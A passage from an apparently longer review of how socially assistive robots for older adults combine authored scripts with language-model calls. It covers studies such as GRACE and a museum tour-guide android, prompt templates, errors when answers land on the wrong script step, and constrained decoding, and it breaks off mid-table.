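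The study is better evidence that people will sit through scripted therapy and enjoy it. All four participants gave the therapy's structure 5 out of 5, and their answers tended to grow longer over the sessions. The script was short, averaging about 24 categories a session, or one every two and a half minutes. Videos, music and the participants' own talk filled much of the remaining time. Therapy that follows a manual suits scripting because the robot asks the questions, which limits the likely topics of the answers.

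When an answer did not fit, the program could rephrase the question, or a hidden operator could speak through the robot. Dino and colleagues do not report how often the operator stepped in, so it is unclear how much of the seven hours the script could have handled alone.

### A robot that does not parse speech

González, Geiskkovitch and Young (2023), in *Say what you want, I'm not listening!*, dealt with unexpected answers by using follow-up questions that don't depend on what the person says. Their NAO robot sits in a person's home until the person touches its head. It asks whether they have time to talk, then asks a general question such as "What has been on your mind lately?" When they stop speaking, it asks a follow-up, listens again, asks a second follow-up, and finally asks whether they want to continue. It recognises only "yes" and "no", at the start and at the end of each round.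 In between, it uses the sound level to judge when the person has finished, and stops waiting after four minutes.

This author expects only one answer at each turn, that the person said something, so the earlier count gives $1^6 = 1$. The robot has 19 opening questions and 25 follow-ups, which it picks at random except where a follow-up would not make sense. It needs no internet connection and makes no recordings, and its designers know every line it can say.

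Fourteen people aged 66 to 88, all living alone, kept the robot for about 48 hours. The researchers asked them to have at least one conversation a day and told them that the robot would not understand them. Participants had a median of seven sessions, and the average session lasted three and a half minutes. Nobody needed a researcher to intervene, although two people had to restart the robot. Nine described specific benefits from the reflection, and several said they spoke freely because nothing was recording them.

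The questionnaire results were less favourable. Anxiety about robots fell by 0.55 points on a six-point scale, but trust in a robot's advice fell by 1 point and the intention to use a robot for long periods fell by 1.17. Discomfort rose by 1.39 points on a seven-point scale. González and colleagues suggest that people began with inflated expectations. This is plausible, but they could not test it without a comparison group.

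So a robot can use a script to support a private monologue without understanding what the person says. This works because the person does the reflecting and knows in advance that the robot won't. The same design would be useless for Ruth's shopping list, where the robot has to identify the items she named, and dangerous if someone mentioned chest pain and the robot asked them to say more.

### How scripts fail

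One participant told Axelsson and colleagues' robot about travelling for the first time in a while and spending time with people they cared about. The robot replied, "That sounds like a tough experience." The mistake came from the rule for choosing the reply. In two of the three rounds, the program chose its acknowledgement from the person's facial expression over the last five seconds of the answer and did not use what the person said. People may well frown while trying to remember something pleasant.

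A neutral line avoids this mistake, but another participant heard "Thank you for sharing that with me" in the same tone each time and concluded that the robot wasn't really listening. Specific praise was more welcome, as when the robot said that something sounded like a great accomplishment. An author can fairly safely script that line for use after the robot has asked about an accomplishment.

Repetition bothered people within a single session, which averaged 31 minutes. The problem should get worse over weeks of use. Three alerts a day for 60 days make 180 reminders, so even with ten wordings, a person who ignored every alert would hear each wording about 18 times. *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (2021) describes a partial remedy, in which the program picks at random among sentences of the same type and adds openings such as "I heard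 that...". MedBuddy's users answered 70.5 per cent of prompts in the first two weeks and 59.2 per cent in the last two, but the study did not vary the wording, so the decline may have had other causes. Ryan's participants said they enjoyed the robot as much at the end of the month as at the beginning, but each of their sessions had new material that someone had to write.

Generated replies can also be repetitive. In *LLM-powered socially assistive robot-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy exercises*, a student complained of "the same responses every time" because the robot always suggested calming down.

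Scripts fail in a different way when a user says something the author did not foresee. One of Axelsson and colleagues' participants asked the robot to repeat a question, and it apparently took the request as the answer and moved on. Another said "Oh wait, I'm thinking" and got the next question. Once someone has reported these problems, they are easy to fix by adding one transition for "repeat" and one for "wait". But testing finds such gaps only if it resembles ordinary use. *When a notification at the right time is not enough* (Rehm and Krummheuer, 2024) describes 17 workshops spent developing a reminder robot with Ida, a woman whose brain injury had damaged her short-term memory. She chose music as the signal, and she smiled and sang along in the workshops, where the people around her told her what was about to happen. At home the robot played the music on time, but she did not know why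 it was playing and became too agitated to go to physiotherapy, and staff unplugged the robot the next day.

Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025), in *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, tested a hospital robot called ARI with 97 patients and relatives in three waves. In the first wave, its dialogue system combined rules, retrieved replies and some generated text. The developers then replaced that system with one that used a language model for the later two waves. Average usability rose from 47.9 to 57.4 and then 69.3 out of 100, still below the 72 that the researchers took as the threshold for a marketable product. Each wave had different participants, and the developers also improved the screen display and speech recognition during the study, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the language model.

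## Calling a language model from within a script

A script can keep its fixed order and still let a language model write some of the lines. At chosen points, the program sends the model a parameterised call, which is a request that people wrote in advance with blanks for the program to fill in during the conversation. The robot speaks the model's reply, and the script continues with its next step.

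GRACE calls a language model from within a script. Vinay and colleagues adapted the open-source designs and software of EVA, the robot for which da Silva and colleagues wrote their memory games, and added calls to OpenAI's models. They drafted the session as plain text, then converted it to XML, a format that labels each piece of content with a tag. EVA's scripting language has commands for talking, listening, playing audio files, storing variables and branching. According to da Silva and colleagues, the XML format makes the language more readable for non-programmers.

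A fragment of such a script might run as follows. The two questions are GRACE's own and the rest is invented.

1. Talk: "Do you have siblings?"
2. Listen, and store the transcript as *answer*.
3. Put *answer* into the template and send the request to the model.
4. Store the model's text as *reply*.
5. Talk: *reply*.
6. Talk: "Do you have a favourite hobby?"

The script's author has placed a generated reply at step 5 and the hobby question after it. The model controls only the wording of that reply.

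### GRACE's session, activity by activity

Vinay and colleagues chose the session's exercises using a manual for cognitive stimulation therapy, a group programme of word games, reminiscence and creative activities for people with dementia.

| Activity | Fixed in advance | Language model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Onboarding | Questions about siblings, hobby and home town; overview of the exercises | A supportive remark or fun fact after each answer |
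| Animal sounds | Recordings of a cow, cat, dog, rooster and horse; the name of the right animal | None |
| Memory list | A shopping list of one to five items; repetition of the missed ones | Helps to judge which items the person recalled |
| Breathing | Three background soundscapes and two minutes of recorded guidance | None |
| Farewell | Thanks, a question about the person's favourite activity, advice on why the exercises matter, a reminder to stay active | None |

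After the animal sounds, the person chooses whether to do the memory or the breathing exercise first. In the memory exercise, the model classifies an answer instead of composing a line, so GRACE speaks generated words only during onboarding. Vinay and colleagues published the full script and all the prompts as appendices. The prompt file is only 2 KB, or a few hundred words, so a clinician could read it in a couple of minutes but couldn't review every reply the model might give.

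The division mostly depends on what the person is likely to say. During the breathing exercise, the person only chooses between a forest, the sea and a cabin with a fireplace, so a model has nothing to respond to. Answers about siblings and home towns are open-ended, and a clumsy reply to one of them does little harm. Asking the model for a fun fact is riskier than asking it for a supportive remark, because it may hallucinate, meaning that it presents a false or invented statement as fact. Someone who grew up in a small Swiss village will probably know more about it than the model does. Vinay and colleagues collected participants' opinions but did not check whether these facts were accurate.

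### The study with 21 older adults

In *GRACE*, Vinay, Tommila and colleagues (2024) tested the second version of their system with 21 healthy German-speaking adults aged 60 and over, after trying a first prototype on 11 healthy people. The 21 participants had an average age of 69, and eight had used a voice assistant before. Each came to a laboratory once, between August and November 2024. A researcher started the session and stayed to supervise, but GRACE led it alone for 10 to 15 minutes. Participants then rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

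| Statement, shortened | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE's response was easy to understand | 6.19 | 0.81 |
| I had fun | 5.95 | 0.86 |
| Working on the exercises with GRACE was useful | 5.76 | 1.14 |
| GRACE motivated me to do the exercises | 5.48 | 1.21 |
| I was able to control the interaction | 5.19 | 1.69 |
| I would continue interacting with GRACE | 5.14 | 1.53 |

All six ratings were significantly above the neutral score of 4. Opinions differed most on control, perhaps because the script let people choose only a soundscape and the order of two exercises.

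Six more items measured working alliance, the sense of working together towards shared goals, and averaged 5.49. Vinay and colleagues describe a six-point scale but tested the answers against 4, the midpoint of a seven-point scale. The midpoint of a six-point scale is 3.5, so the test would have been slightly too strict. However, the reported figures don't fit a six-point scale. The item on mutual respect has an average of 5.81 and a standard deviation of 1.25. If the top score were 6, the 21 participants would have fallen short of it by only four points in total, and the standard deviation could be at most 0.87, which would require one person to account for all four points. Either the items had seven points or one of the figures is wrong.

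In interviews, people called GRACE clear, friendly and polite, and some said it understood even mumbled speech. Others complained that it responded slowly ("Her reaction is a bit slow") and misunderstood them. One said "the answers were very stereotypical", and another found the robot impersonal. Several wanted exercises tailored to them or more open conversation.

Participants liked the session, but the study had no comparison group, and a fully scripted GRACE might have scored as well as the hybrid one. Ratings had improved since the first prototype, but the team had also changed the robot's colour, added indicator lights and a game, switched from English to German and recruited older people. Participants may also have been polite to the researchers, although the questionnaires were anonymous and students from outside the team did the interviews. The team excluded people with cognitive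 impairments, so nobody in the study had dementia. *Evaluating the GRACE voice assistant for dementia care* later reported the views of caregivers and professionals.

The ratings also cover the whole session, so they don't measure the generated replies separately from the scripted lines. The person who found the answers stereotypical may have meant the scripted lines or the generated ones. A template that requires a supportive remark after every answer could easily produce remarks that sound alike. The team could test this by running the same session with a scripted acknowledgement after each onboarding question and comparing the two versions.

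### What goes into a call

The clearest account of a call's inputs comes from a robot travel agent. Yamazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2022), in *Tourist Guidance Robot Based on HyperCLOVA*, describe an android that helped visitors to a Tokyo museum choose between two tourist sights. It used HyperCLOVA, a Japanese language model with 82 billion parameters. They write the call that produces a recommendation as

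$$\{s, d, p\} \mapsto u$$

where $s$ is a summary of the sight, $d$ is information found by a search, $p$ is a reason to recommend the sight, taken where possible from the customer's earlier answers, and $u$ is what the robot says. When the customer asks a question, the inputs are different:

$$\{s_1, s_2, d_1, d_2, r, q\} \mapsto a$$

The inputs to this request are the summaries and search results for both sights, the recommended sight $r$ and the question $q$, and the model returns the answer $a$. The inputs don't include the customer's earlier answers. Suppose a man tells the robot that he is travelling with a baby and later asks whether one of the sights has many stairs. The program has stored the fact about the baby, but the request leaves it out, so the model can't take a pushchair into account. Writing out the inputs lets an author find such gaps before anyone talks to the robot.

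The table below shows an invented template for Ruth's robot. Curly brackets mark the blanks.

| Part | Template | Filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Role | You write lines for a friendly robot that does exercises with {name}. | You write lines for a friendly robot that does exercises with Ruth. |
| Profile | About {name}: {profile} | About Ruth: 78, a retired bus driver, loves gardening. |
| History | Earlier today: {history} | Earlier today: Ruth said she slept well. |
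| Last scripted line | The robot has just asked: {question} | The robot has just asked: What did you like to grow in your garden? |
| User's last answer | {name} answered: {answer} | Ruth answered: Tomatoes, mostly. The slugs got the rest. |
| Task | Write a comment that shows the robot took in this answer. | Write a comment that shows the robot took in this answer. |
| Length limit | Use at most {limit} words. | Use at most 20 words. |
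| Temperature (sent as a setting beside the text) | {temperature} | 0.7 |

Only the user's answer has to change at every call. The role and the task usually stay the same for a whole activity, and the profile might change once a month. The author can also set the temperature separately for each job. A comment on tomatoes can vary from day to day, but a call that checks whether Ruth said "pears" needs a low temperature because it should return the same result each time.

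A profile helps only if it is relevant to the task. If Ruth's profile mentioned her late husband, the model might bring him up in a comment about slugs. The author can avoid this by sending only the parts of the profile that suit the current activity. Similarly, a longer history gives the model more context but also more irrelevant or misheard text.

A script can limit the length of a reply with an instruction or a token cap. An instruction such as "at most 20 words" (eight seconds of speech at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute) usually produces a complete short sentence, but the model may exceed the limit. A token cap always holds, but it can cut the text off mid-word. A sensible template uses both, with the cap set well above the instructed length so that it only stops replies that run far too long.

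Many templates also include examples. Yamazaki and colleagues' templates contain a line of instruction, then sample exchanges, then the new case. In *Using Large Language Models to Shape Social Robots’ Speech* (2023), Sevilla-Salcedo, Fernández-Rodicio and colleagues, who work on robots for older adults in Spain, call prompting with several examples few-shot and prompting with none zero-shot. Examples show the model what tone and format to use, but they also make the request longer, which slows the reply. Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues cite a rule that a robot should respond within two seconds, and other research in which users preferred about one second.

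### Passing information between the script and the model

To Ruth, scripted and generated lines all come from the same robot. Requests to the model therefore have to include the scripted lines, and the script has to store anything important from the generated part of the conversation in its variables.

Suppose the robot asks, "Do you have siblings?", and a user says, "Two, both older." If the request to the language model contains only her answer, nothing in it shows that she means siblings, and the model might reply about her children. Including the last scripted question in the request prevents this and adds a few words to the template.

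Information from a conversation with the model can also fail to reach the script. Suppose Ruth tells the robot that she gave up her garden when she moved into a flat. The model writes a kind reply, but no command stores what she said. Ten minutes later, the script reaches the line "Have you been out in the garden this week?" Each line is fine by itself, but together they make the robot seem not to have listened.

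The android avoids this by handling each answer twice. In the interview part of the conversation, a simple program extracts the facts it needs, while a separate call to the model writes a comment. The android first asks who the customer is travelling with. If the answer is family, it asks whether children are coming and then how old they are. If the customer is alone or with a friend, it skips those questions. The stored facts come only from the customer's words, so a bad comment can't corrupt them.

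The android asks what the customer cares about when travelling, but its recommendation ignores the answer. Yamazaki and colleagues included the question because people find it satisfying to be listened to. This may be harmless in a five-minute chat about museums, but it would be a mistake in an assistive robot, because a person who has told the robot what matters to them may reasonably expect later sessions to reflect it.

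The model can also promise things that aren't in the script. If a generated reply ends, "I'll ask you about the tomatoes again tomorrow", the robot won't ask unless the program detects the promise and adds the question to tomorrow's script. An author can forbid promises in the template, or store each generated reply and use a later call to check it for promises.

### When an answer lands on the wrong step

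The most troublesome hand-over errors involve questions. Suppose Ruth's robot leads stretches as well as memory exercises, and uses the template above to comment on the garden.

| Step in the script | Robot's words | Text the program receives | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the garden | "What did you like to grow in your garden?" | "Tomatoes, mostly." | Calls the model |
| Comment | "Home-grown tomatoes are hard to beat. Do you still grow them?" | None, because this step has no listen command | Moves on at once |
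| Ask about the knee | "Is your knee hurting today?" | "No, not since I moved." | Records that her knee doesn't hurt |
| Ask if she is ready | "Shall we do the standing stretches?" | "Yes, it is a bit, actually." | Starts the standing stretches |

Ruth hears two questions in a row and answers the one about tomatoes. The program treats her "no" as an answer about her knee. When she then answers the knee question, the program treats her "yes" as agreement to stand up. The finite-state machine is now one question ahead of Ruth's answers. Each pair of state and input is valid, so the program detects no error and logs that Ruth denied any pain and agreed to exercise.

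The simplest remedy is to add "Do not ask a question. End with a statement." to the template. The model might then write, "Home-grown tomatoes are hard to beat." The next question Ruth hears is the one about her knee, so her answer goes to the right step.

Yamazaki and colleagues use this remedy in the android's interview. One template produces questions and another produces only comments, which mostly repeat what the customer said. If a comment still contains a question, the program discards the comment and requests a new one.

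The extra check is useful because models don't always obey instructions. Suppose the model ignores the ban once in 50 replies and the session has four generated comments. The chance that at least one comment contains a question is $1 - 0.98^4$, or about 8 per cent. Someone who used the robot every day would encounter the problem about once every two weeks. A search for question marks would catch most of these, but it would miss "I'd love to hear whether you still grow them", which invites an answer just as strongly.

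A ban on questions rules out follow-up questions, which are one of the best ways to show interest. A scriptwriter can keep them by giving them a place in the script. The android's opening chat, for example, has three turns. The android first asks a fixed question, "What do you do for a living?" The model then writes a follow-up question, and the script has the android listen for the answer. Finally, the model writes a comment without a question. Yamazaki and colleagues included this chat partly to teach people that they could speak in full sentences, since many people answer robots with just "yes" or "OK".

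A script can also let the model finish a whole topic before moving on. No robot study has compared ways of doing this, but *Towards Conversational Patient History-Taking* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares them in a voice agent that interviews patients before a dementia assessment. Specialists wrote scripts for about 30 topics, each with a main question and three or four follow-ups that depend on the answer. For 15 patients, the model received all the scripts in a single prompt. For another 15, it received one topic at a time and got the next only after the patient had addressed the current one.

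When the agent worked through the script one topic at a time, patients spoke more per turn (39.5 words against 31.8) and the agent recovered better from misunderstandings. When it had the whole script at once, it covered more topics but in less depth. A review of the agent's and a clinician's interviews established which symptoms each patient had. The agent picked up 88 per cent of them when it worked topic by topic and 79 per cent when it had the whole script, but with 15 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. Even with careful scripts, one participant complained that the agent "asked 2 or 3 at once".

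The three remedies suit different situations. Ruth's robot needs one definite fact about her knee, so the comment before the question about her knee should not include another question. If the aim is to hear about her garden, the model can keep asking questions until she wants to stop, as long as the program waits until then to move on to her knee.

### Splitting the work into small calls

Besides comments, the android's language model wrote a one-line summary of each sight, picked out the ticket price from a page of information, recommended one sight, argued against the other and answered questions. It also determined which of two pronunciations a Japanese character needed, because the speech synthesiser often chose the wrong one. In a later article, *Building a hospitable and reliable dialogue system for android robots*, Yamazaki, Yoshikawa and colleagues (2023) explain that systems built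 from a language model alone often produce irrelevant, inconsistent or contradictory lines. They therefore divided the conversation into small tasks, each with its own call to the model, inside an authored scenario.

Small calls are easier to test. An author can run the summary template on fifty descriptions and read the summaries without holding a conversation. When the robot says something wrong, the author can use the stored inputs and outputs of each call to find where the mistake arose. But each call adds to the wait, and when one call depends on another, errors accumulate. If three calls in a row each succeed 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, all three succeed about 86 per cent of the time.

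Generation was slow, so the designers avoided some of the waiting by calling the model before the conversation. For each sight, the model generated ten questions, such as "Do you like to have magical experiences?" for a museum of optical illusions, and the system kept at most three. Generating lines in advance also lets a person read them and delete the bad ones, and the approved lines are then as predictable as lines that a person wrote.

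The android competed in the Dialogue Robot Competition 2022. According to *Overview of Dialogue Robot Competition 2022* (2022), every team used the same android and the same basic control software so that they could concentrate on managing the dialogue. Museum visitors talked with the robot for about five minutes and then filled in a survey. Yamazaki and colleagues' system came second in the preliminary round, with the highest score for trustworthiness, and first in the final. Its naturalness score was low compared with its other scores. The team suspected this was because they had not fixed the wording of the robot's lines.

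The result is encouraging for hybrid dialogue because the system beat rule-based competitors on identical hardware, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the language model. The system also used a speech recogniser trained on place names and landmarks, which cut the share of wrong characters in tourist conversations from 8.37 to 3.59 per cent. A robot that hears better will seem more trustworthy whether its lines are scripted or generated. The task was also to promote a choice that the organisers had made in advance, which is very different from helping someone with dementia.

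Yamazaki and colleagues list delays, hallucinations and poor coordination between words and body as remaining problems. Their rule for facial expressions illustrates the last problem. The robot smiled most of the time, but if a generated line contained an exclamation mark, it opened its eyes wide and raised its eyebrows to look surprised. Under that rule, the robot would look surprised while saying "I'm so sorry to hear that!" Someone who scripts a line can choose a facial expression for it, but generated lines need a rule that works for sentences nobody has seen in advance.

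### Rewording lines that people wrote

A more cautious approach is to have the model vary the wording of content that people have written. *Using Deep Learning for Implementing Paraphrasing in a Social Robot* describes a module that does this for Mini, a robot that speaks Spanish and English. The module can run on the robot's own computer or on an external server.

Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues developed the idea further because fixed lines made their robots repetitive and boring. They wanted to keep handwritten text where it has advantages, such as when the robot needs information from the user. They tried several models, including GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Some reworded the Spanish sentence directly. For others, the program translated the sentence into English, had the model reword it, and translated the result back. The limitations they list include the computation required, the delay,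 the reliance on commercial models and the lack of any evaluation by users.

Rewording adds variety without changing the order of the conversation, but it doesn't help the robot respond to things the script didn't anticipate. If Ruth says that slugs ate her tomatoes, a reworded "Thank you for telling me" still doesn't respond to what she said. Rewording can also change the meaning of a line. "Take one tablet at eight, with food" might become "Have your tablet with your eight o'clock meal", which sounds equivalent but could lead someone who eats at seven to take the tablet an hour early. Translating into another language and back adds two more chances for the meaning to change.

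Most of this risk disappears if the rewording happens before the conversation. For a medication reminder, a model could propose a hundred wordings in a minute, and a nurse could approve the best sixty. Someone who let all 180 alerts play over 60 days would hear each wording only three times, with no delay and no text that a nurse hadn't read. But a nurse has to read the wordings, and do so again whenever the prescription changes.

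Sevilla-Salcedo and colleagues also built a module that writes new material in three calls. The first picks a topic, the second describes it, and the third adapts the description to the type of person listening. Unlike with rewording, the model generates the content itself, which gives the robot something to talk about when it has no task.

A related approach keeps the scripted flow but replaces individual authored replies. Basar, Balaji and colleagues present HyLECA in *Findings from the Employing Large Language Models in Hybrid Task-oriented Chatbots*. HyLECA is an open-source framework for text chatbots that help people stop smoking or learn about sexual health. Its conversations follow scripted flows, and the replies can come from a stored collection or from a model. In the experiments with users, the chatbots mainly used the scripted parts. The researchers then had several language models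 write alternatives to the human-written replies in the recorded conversations.

Robot designers could use the same method, since it tests generated replies on real remarks without exposing anyone to those replies. A reviewer can compare the human reply with the generated one and judge which is better, or whether either is unsafe. But the comparison is valid for only one turn at a time, because the user's next remark in the recording responds to the human reply, and nobody knows what the user would have said to the generated one. A generated reply that ends with a stray question might look friendlier than the original in such a comparison, but send the user's next answer to the wrong step of the script in a real conversation.

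### A life story in the template

In all these designs, the quality of a reply depends on what the program can put into the blanks. For someone with dementia, the most useful facts may be ones the person can no longer supply. One of GRACE's participants pointed this out, having seen their mother respond to words such as "garden", "dog" and "favourite food". A robot could use such cues if somebody told it about them.

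Zhao and colleagues built Speaking Memories, a system for talking about personal photographs. Before a session, family members or caregivers upload pictures and answer questions through a website. The questions follow a framework from dementia care that covers what matters to the person, meaningful activities, mealtimes, medication, mobility and comfort during personal care. At each turn, the program fills in a template, and GPT-4o uses it to write the reply. The template includes personal information from the website, the chosen photograph, pictures of the person's face, the person's latest answer, advice on how to encourage reminiscence, and an adjustable amount of the conversation so far.

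The model has much more freedom here than in GRACE. The greeting and the purpose of the session come in a set order, and then the person chooses a photograph on a tablet. From then on, the model comments and asks questions until the person wants another photograph. Because no scripted question follows the generated one, an answer is less likely to be matched to the wrong step. But nobody has specified what the conversation about a photograph must cover.

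Zhao and colleagues analysed sessions with 11 people with dementia and one healthy older adult. Each person took part in one session of 5 to 30 minutes. The team compared two set-ups of the Pepper robot. One used Pepper's own computer, microphones and camera, and the other added an external computer with better sensors.

| Measure | Pepper's own hardware | External computer |
|---|---|---|
| Time from end of speech to start of reply | 9.25 seconds | 5.89 seconds |
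| Replies that fitted the conversation, as judged by two raters | 88.3% | 92.3% |
| Interactions without a technical interruption or help from a researcher | 84.8% | 100% |

Even the faster set-up took 5.89 seconds, almost three times the two-second limit. The call to the model took 4.48 of those seconds, so better hardware on the robot could not have brought the total within the limit. In this set-up, 92.3 per cent of replies fit the conversation, so an average session of about 17 turns has roughly one that doesn't.

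Participants with dementia rated the quality of the interaction 4.5 out of 5. Caregivers rated the naturalness of the dialogue 3.5 on average, but gave 4.5 when asked whether they would recommend the system. Two people lost interest after a few exchanges, and one of them had been agitated before the session began. Others talked at length about their families and thanked the robot for showing their photographs.

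Both set-ups used the same biographical information, so the study can't show how much that information contributed. People might have enjoyed looking at their own photographs with a robot that had no other information about them. A direct test would run the same template with the personal details left blank. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-4o's replies sometimes lacked any link to the person, or used language too complex for someone with dementia, even though the template supplied the biography and the advice.

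Putting a life story in the template also raises a privacy problem that GRACE's small talk mostly avoids. Zhao and colleagues keep raw recordings on local machines, but each call sends the transcript, personal details and encoded pictures of the person's face to a commercial model in the cloud. They plan to try smaller models that run on the robot's own computer or on a care home's server. For now, the person who fills in the website decides what information is sent, and that is often a relative rather than the person it describes.

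## Letting the model choose among prepared options

A language model can help run a script without writing anything the user hears. In a constrained decision, the model reads what a person said and returns one item from a list people fixed in advance. Prewritten code then acts on that item.

When Ruth's robot asks whether her knee hurts, the model might choose from "yes", "no" and "unclear". If she answers, "Well, it grumbled a bit on the stairs", a program that searches for the word "yes" finds nothing. The model can return "yes", and the script can then move to the seated stretches that a physiotherapist wrote for bad days. People still write every line, but the robot can handle answers phrased in many more ways. The remaining risk is that the model picks the wrong option and the robot says an approved line at the wrong moment.

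### Four uses

| Use | Ruth says | List | What the authored code does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an answer | "It grumbled a bit on the stairs." | yes, no, unclear | Selects seated or standing stretches |
| Judge whether a task was done | "I managed the left arm." | done, partly done, not done, unclear | Moves on or offers the exercise again |
| Choose the next step | "I'd rather do my words today." | stretches, memory list, finish | Jumps to that part of the script |
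| Choose a prepared line | "My sister's coming on Sunday." | Eight approved comments, by number | Plays the chosen comment |

GRACE's memory exercise classifies answers in this way. *The Future of Intelligent Healthcare* (2024) gives a prompt that classifies requests to an assistive robot. The model returns one function name if the person wants entertainment and another if they want to talk about the past. Neither function fits if the person says, "I feel dizzy." *MistyPilot* uses a longer list, with separate actions for starting a task, changing it, deleting it and storing something in memory. If a user planning a day trip changes the return time, the model selects the "update" action and the program changes only that detail.

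A script can use fixed rules for some choices of next step and a model for others. *SHERPA* (2025), a framework for running language models inside state machines, lets either one select the next transition. An author could use a rule when Ruth presses a "stop" button and a model when she says she has had enough.

Choosing among prepared lines is older than current language models. *Dialogue Design and Management for Multi-Session Casual Conversation with Older Adults* (2019) describes LISSA, an on-screen character for people who want to practise conversation. Geriatricians guided its topics and content. The researchers compared the automated version with eight conversations in which a hidden person selected LISSA's lines.

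### Keeping the model to the list

The simplest method is to instruct the model to choose, for example with "Answer only with yes, no or unclear." Models usually comply, but a model may return "Probably yes" or add an explanation, and the code may not recognise the reply.

A program can also check the output against a schema, a formal description of what it will accept. If the output doesn't match, the program rejects it and has to call the model again or use a fallback line. A second call may not help. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, found that small models' formatting failures persisted across temperatures and repeated samples.

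Constrained decoding prevents invalid output while the model is writing. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the procedure. Before each token, a program checks which tokens could continue a permitted output. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, rescales the rest so that they add up to 1, and draws from those. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula that, in shortened notation, reads

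$$P_C(s_t) = \frac{P(s_t)\,\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{s \in V_C} P(s)$$

Here $P(s_t)$ is the model's original probability for token $s_t$, given the text so far, and $V_C$ is the set of tokens allowed at this point. The term $\mathbf{1}[s_t \in V_C]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other. $Z_t$ is the total original probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose Ruth answers the knee question with "You know what knees are like." The probabilities below are invented, and each option is a single token.

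| Next token | Original probability | List with "unclear" | List without "unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" (the start of a sentence) | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| "unclear" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "yes" | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| "no" | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With only "yes" and "no" on the list, $Z_t$ is 0.30, so the probability of "yes" rises from 0.20 to 0.67, even though Ruth has given no more information about her knee. If the program treated 0.67 as the model's confidence, it would mostly be measuring the effect of the list.

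Constrained decoding therefore guarantees a valid choice, but the choice can still be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues prove that constrained decoding cannot lower the probability of the right answer if the answer is on the list and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same. Dividing by $Z_t$ can't make a probability smaller, because $Z_t$ is never more than 1. If the right answer is missing from the list, its probability falls to zero. In one of their tests, a small model had to join the last letters of several names. Constraining the final answer raised accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 per cent.

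Options that take several tokens can cause another problem, because the program rescales the probabilities at every token. Suppose the list contains "stretch" and "take break". The model gives "stretch" a probability of 0.3 and "take" 0.4, but after "take" it gives "break" only 0.1, because it was probably going to write "take your time". The whole option "take break" therefore has a probability of 0.04, far below that of "stretch". Rescaling raises "stretch" to 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and "take" to 0.57. Since only "break" is permitted after "take", "take break" also ends up at 0.57 and becomes the more likely choice. Single-token labels such as A, B and C avoid this problem.

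Chavan measured the difference between valid and correct output in five small models on 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 78.6 to 100 per cent of outputs fitted the schema without constraints, and all of them did with constraints. The constraints eliminated errors such as writing a price as text instead of a number. But one model that had to request both a web search and an email requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema accepted a single request. Another model requested both, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

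A strict format can also leave a model no room to work out its answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that this is a particular problem for small models, which may need to write down intermediate steps. A designer can let the model reason freely and constrain only its final choice, but the user then has to wait for the reasoning.

Estimates differ on how much delay constrained decoding itself adds. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) reports a substantial delay per request, even for optimised versions. In Chavan's tests, one tool prepared a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and slowed most models by under 4 per cent, while another took 2.0 to 4.9 seconds on average to prepare a schema. A robot's lists of options rarely change during a session, so its program can prepare the schemas beforehand.

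### Ten decisions in a row

Suppose a session contains ten constrained decisions, and the model gets each one right 97 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of a session without any mistake is

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

About one session in four contains at least one wrong turn. To bring this down to one in ten, each decision would have to be right about 99 per cent of the time.

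An "unclear" option lets the robot ask again instead of acting on a guess. The table shows three invented cases, in which the robot repeats its question until the model returns something other than "unclear".

| Case | Right | Unclear | Wrong | Sessions without a mistake | Extra questions per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "unclear" option | 97% | None | 3% | 74% | 0 |
| "Unclear" replaces most wrong choices and a few right ones | 93% | 6% | 1% | 90% | 0.6 |
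| "Unclear" replaces only right choices | 87% | 10% | 3% | 71% | 1.1 |

In the middle row, the robot eventually gets either a right or a wrong choice, so each decision ends in a wrong choice with probability 1/94. The session therefore goes well with probability $(93/94)^{10}$, or about 0.90, and the robot asks roughly two extra questions every three sessions. In the bottom row, the robot asks more questions and still makes slightly more mistakes. The option helps only if the model uses it for answers that it would otherwise misread.

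These calculations assume that each attempt at a question succeeds or fails independently. If Ruth's accent causes the recogniser to fail the first time, it may fail the second time too. An author can change the wording on the second attempt or offer buttons on a screen, and should limit the number of attempts.

The calculations also count all mistakes equally. Ruth may not notice if the robot confuses two comments about her sister, but if it misses a report of knee pain, it may lead her through the wrong exercise. It would make sense for the robot to confirm safety-related choices with her, as in "So your knee hurts today. Is that right?", and to act on the others without checking.

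### A state machine that leads and a model that judges

Sharma, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection*, tested a language model as a judge of open-ended answers. The system used a chat window to speak for robots that children were building at a summer camp.

1. The state machine asks an authored question, such as "What did you get done today?"
2. If the question has a menu, the child's selection determines the next state.
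3. If the question is open, the model returns YES or NO for whether the answer is relevant and detailed enough.
4. After YES, the state machine moves on to its next question.
5. After NO, a separate call to the model writes a follow-up question, and the child's new answer goes back to step 3.
6. After three follow-ups, the state machine moves on anyway.

The prompt for step 3 includes keywords for what a good answer should cover and five to ten sample answers, each with the correct judgement and a reason. One child answered "coding" and, when asked in a follow-up to be more specific, wrote, "I coded my robot to move and say word problems."

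Nine children aged 9 to 13 used the system for about six minutes each. The researchers compared the model's judgements with their own.

| Researchers' judgement | Model returned YES | Model returned NO |
|---|---|---|
| Answer was sufficient | 55 | 1 |
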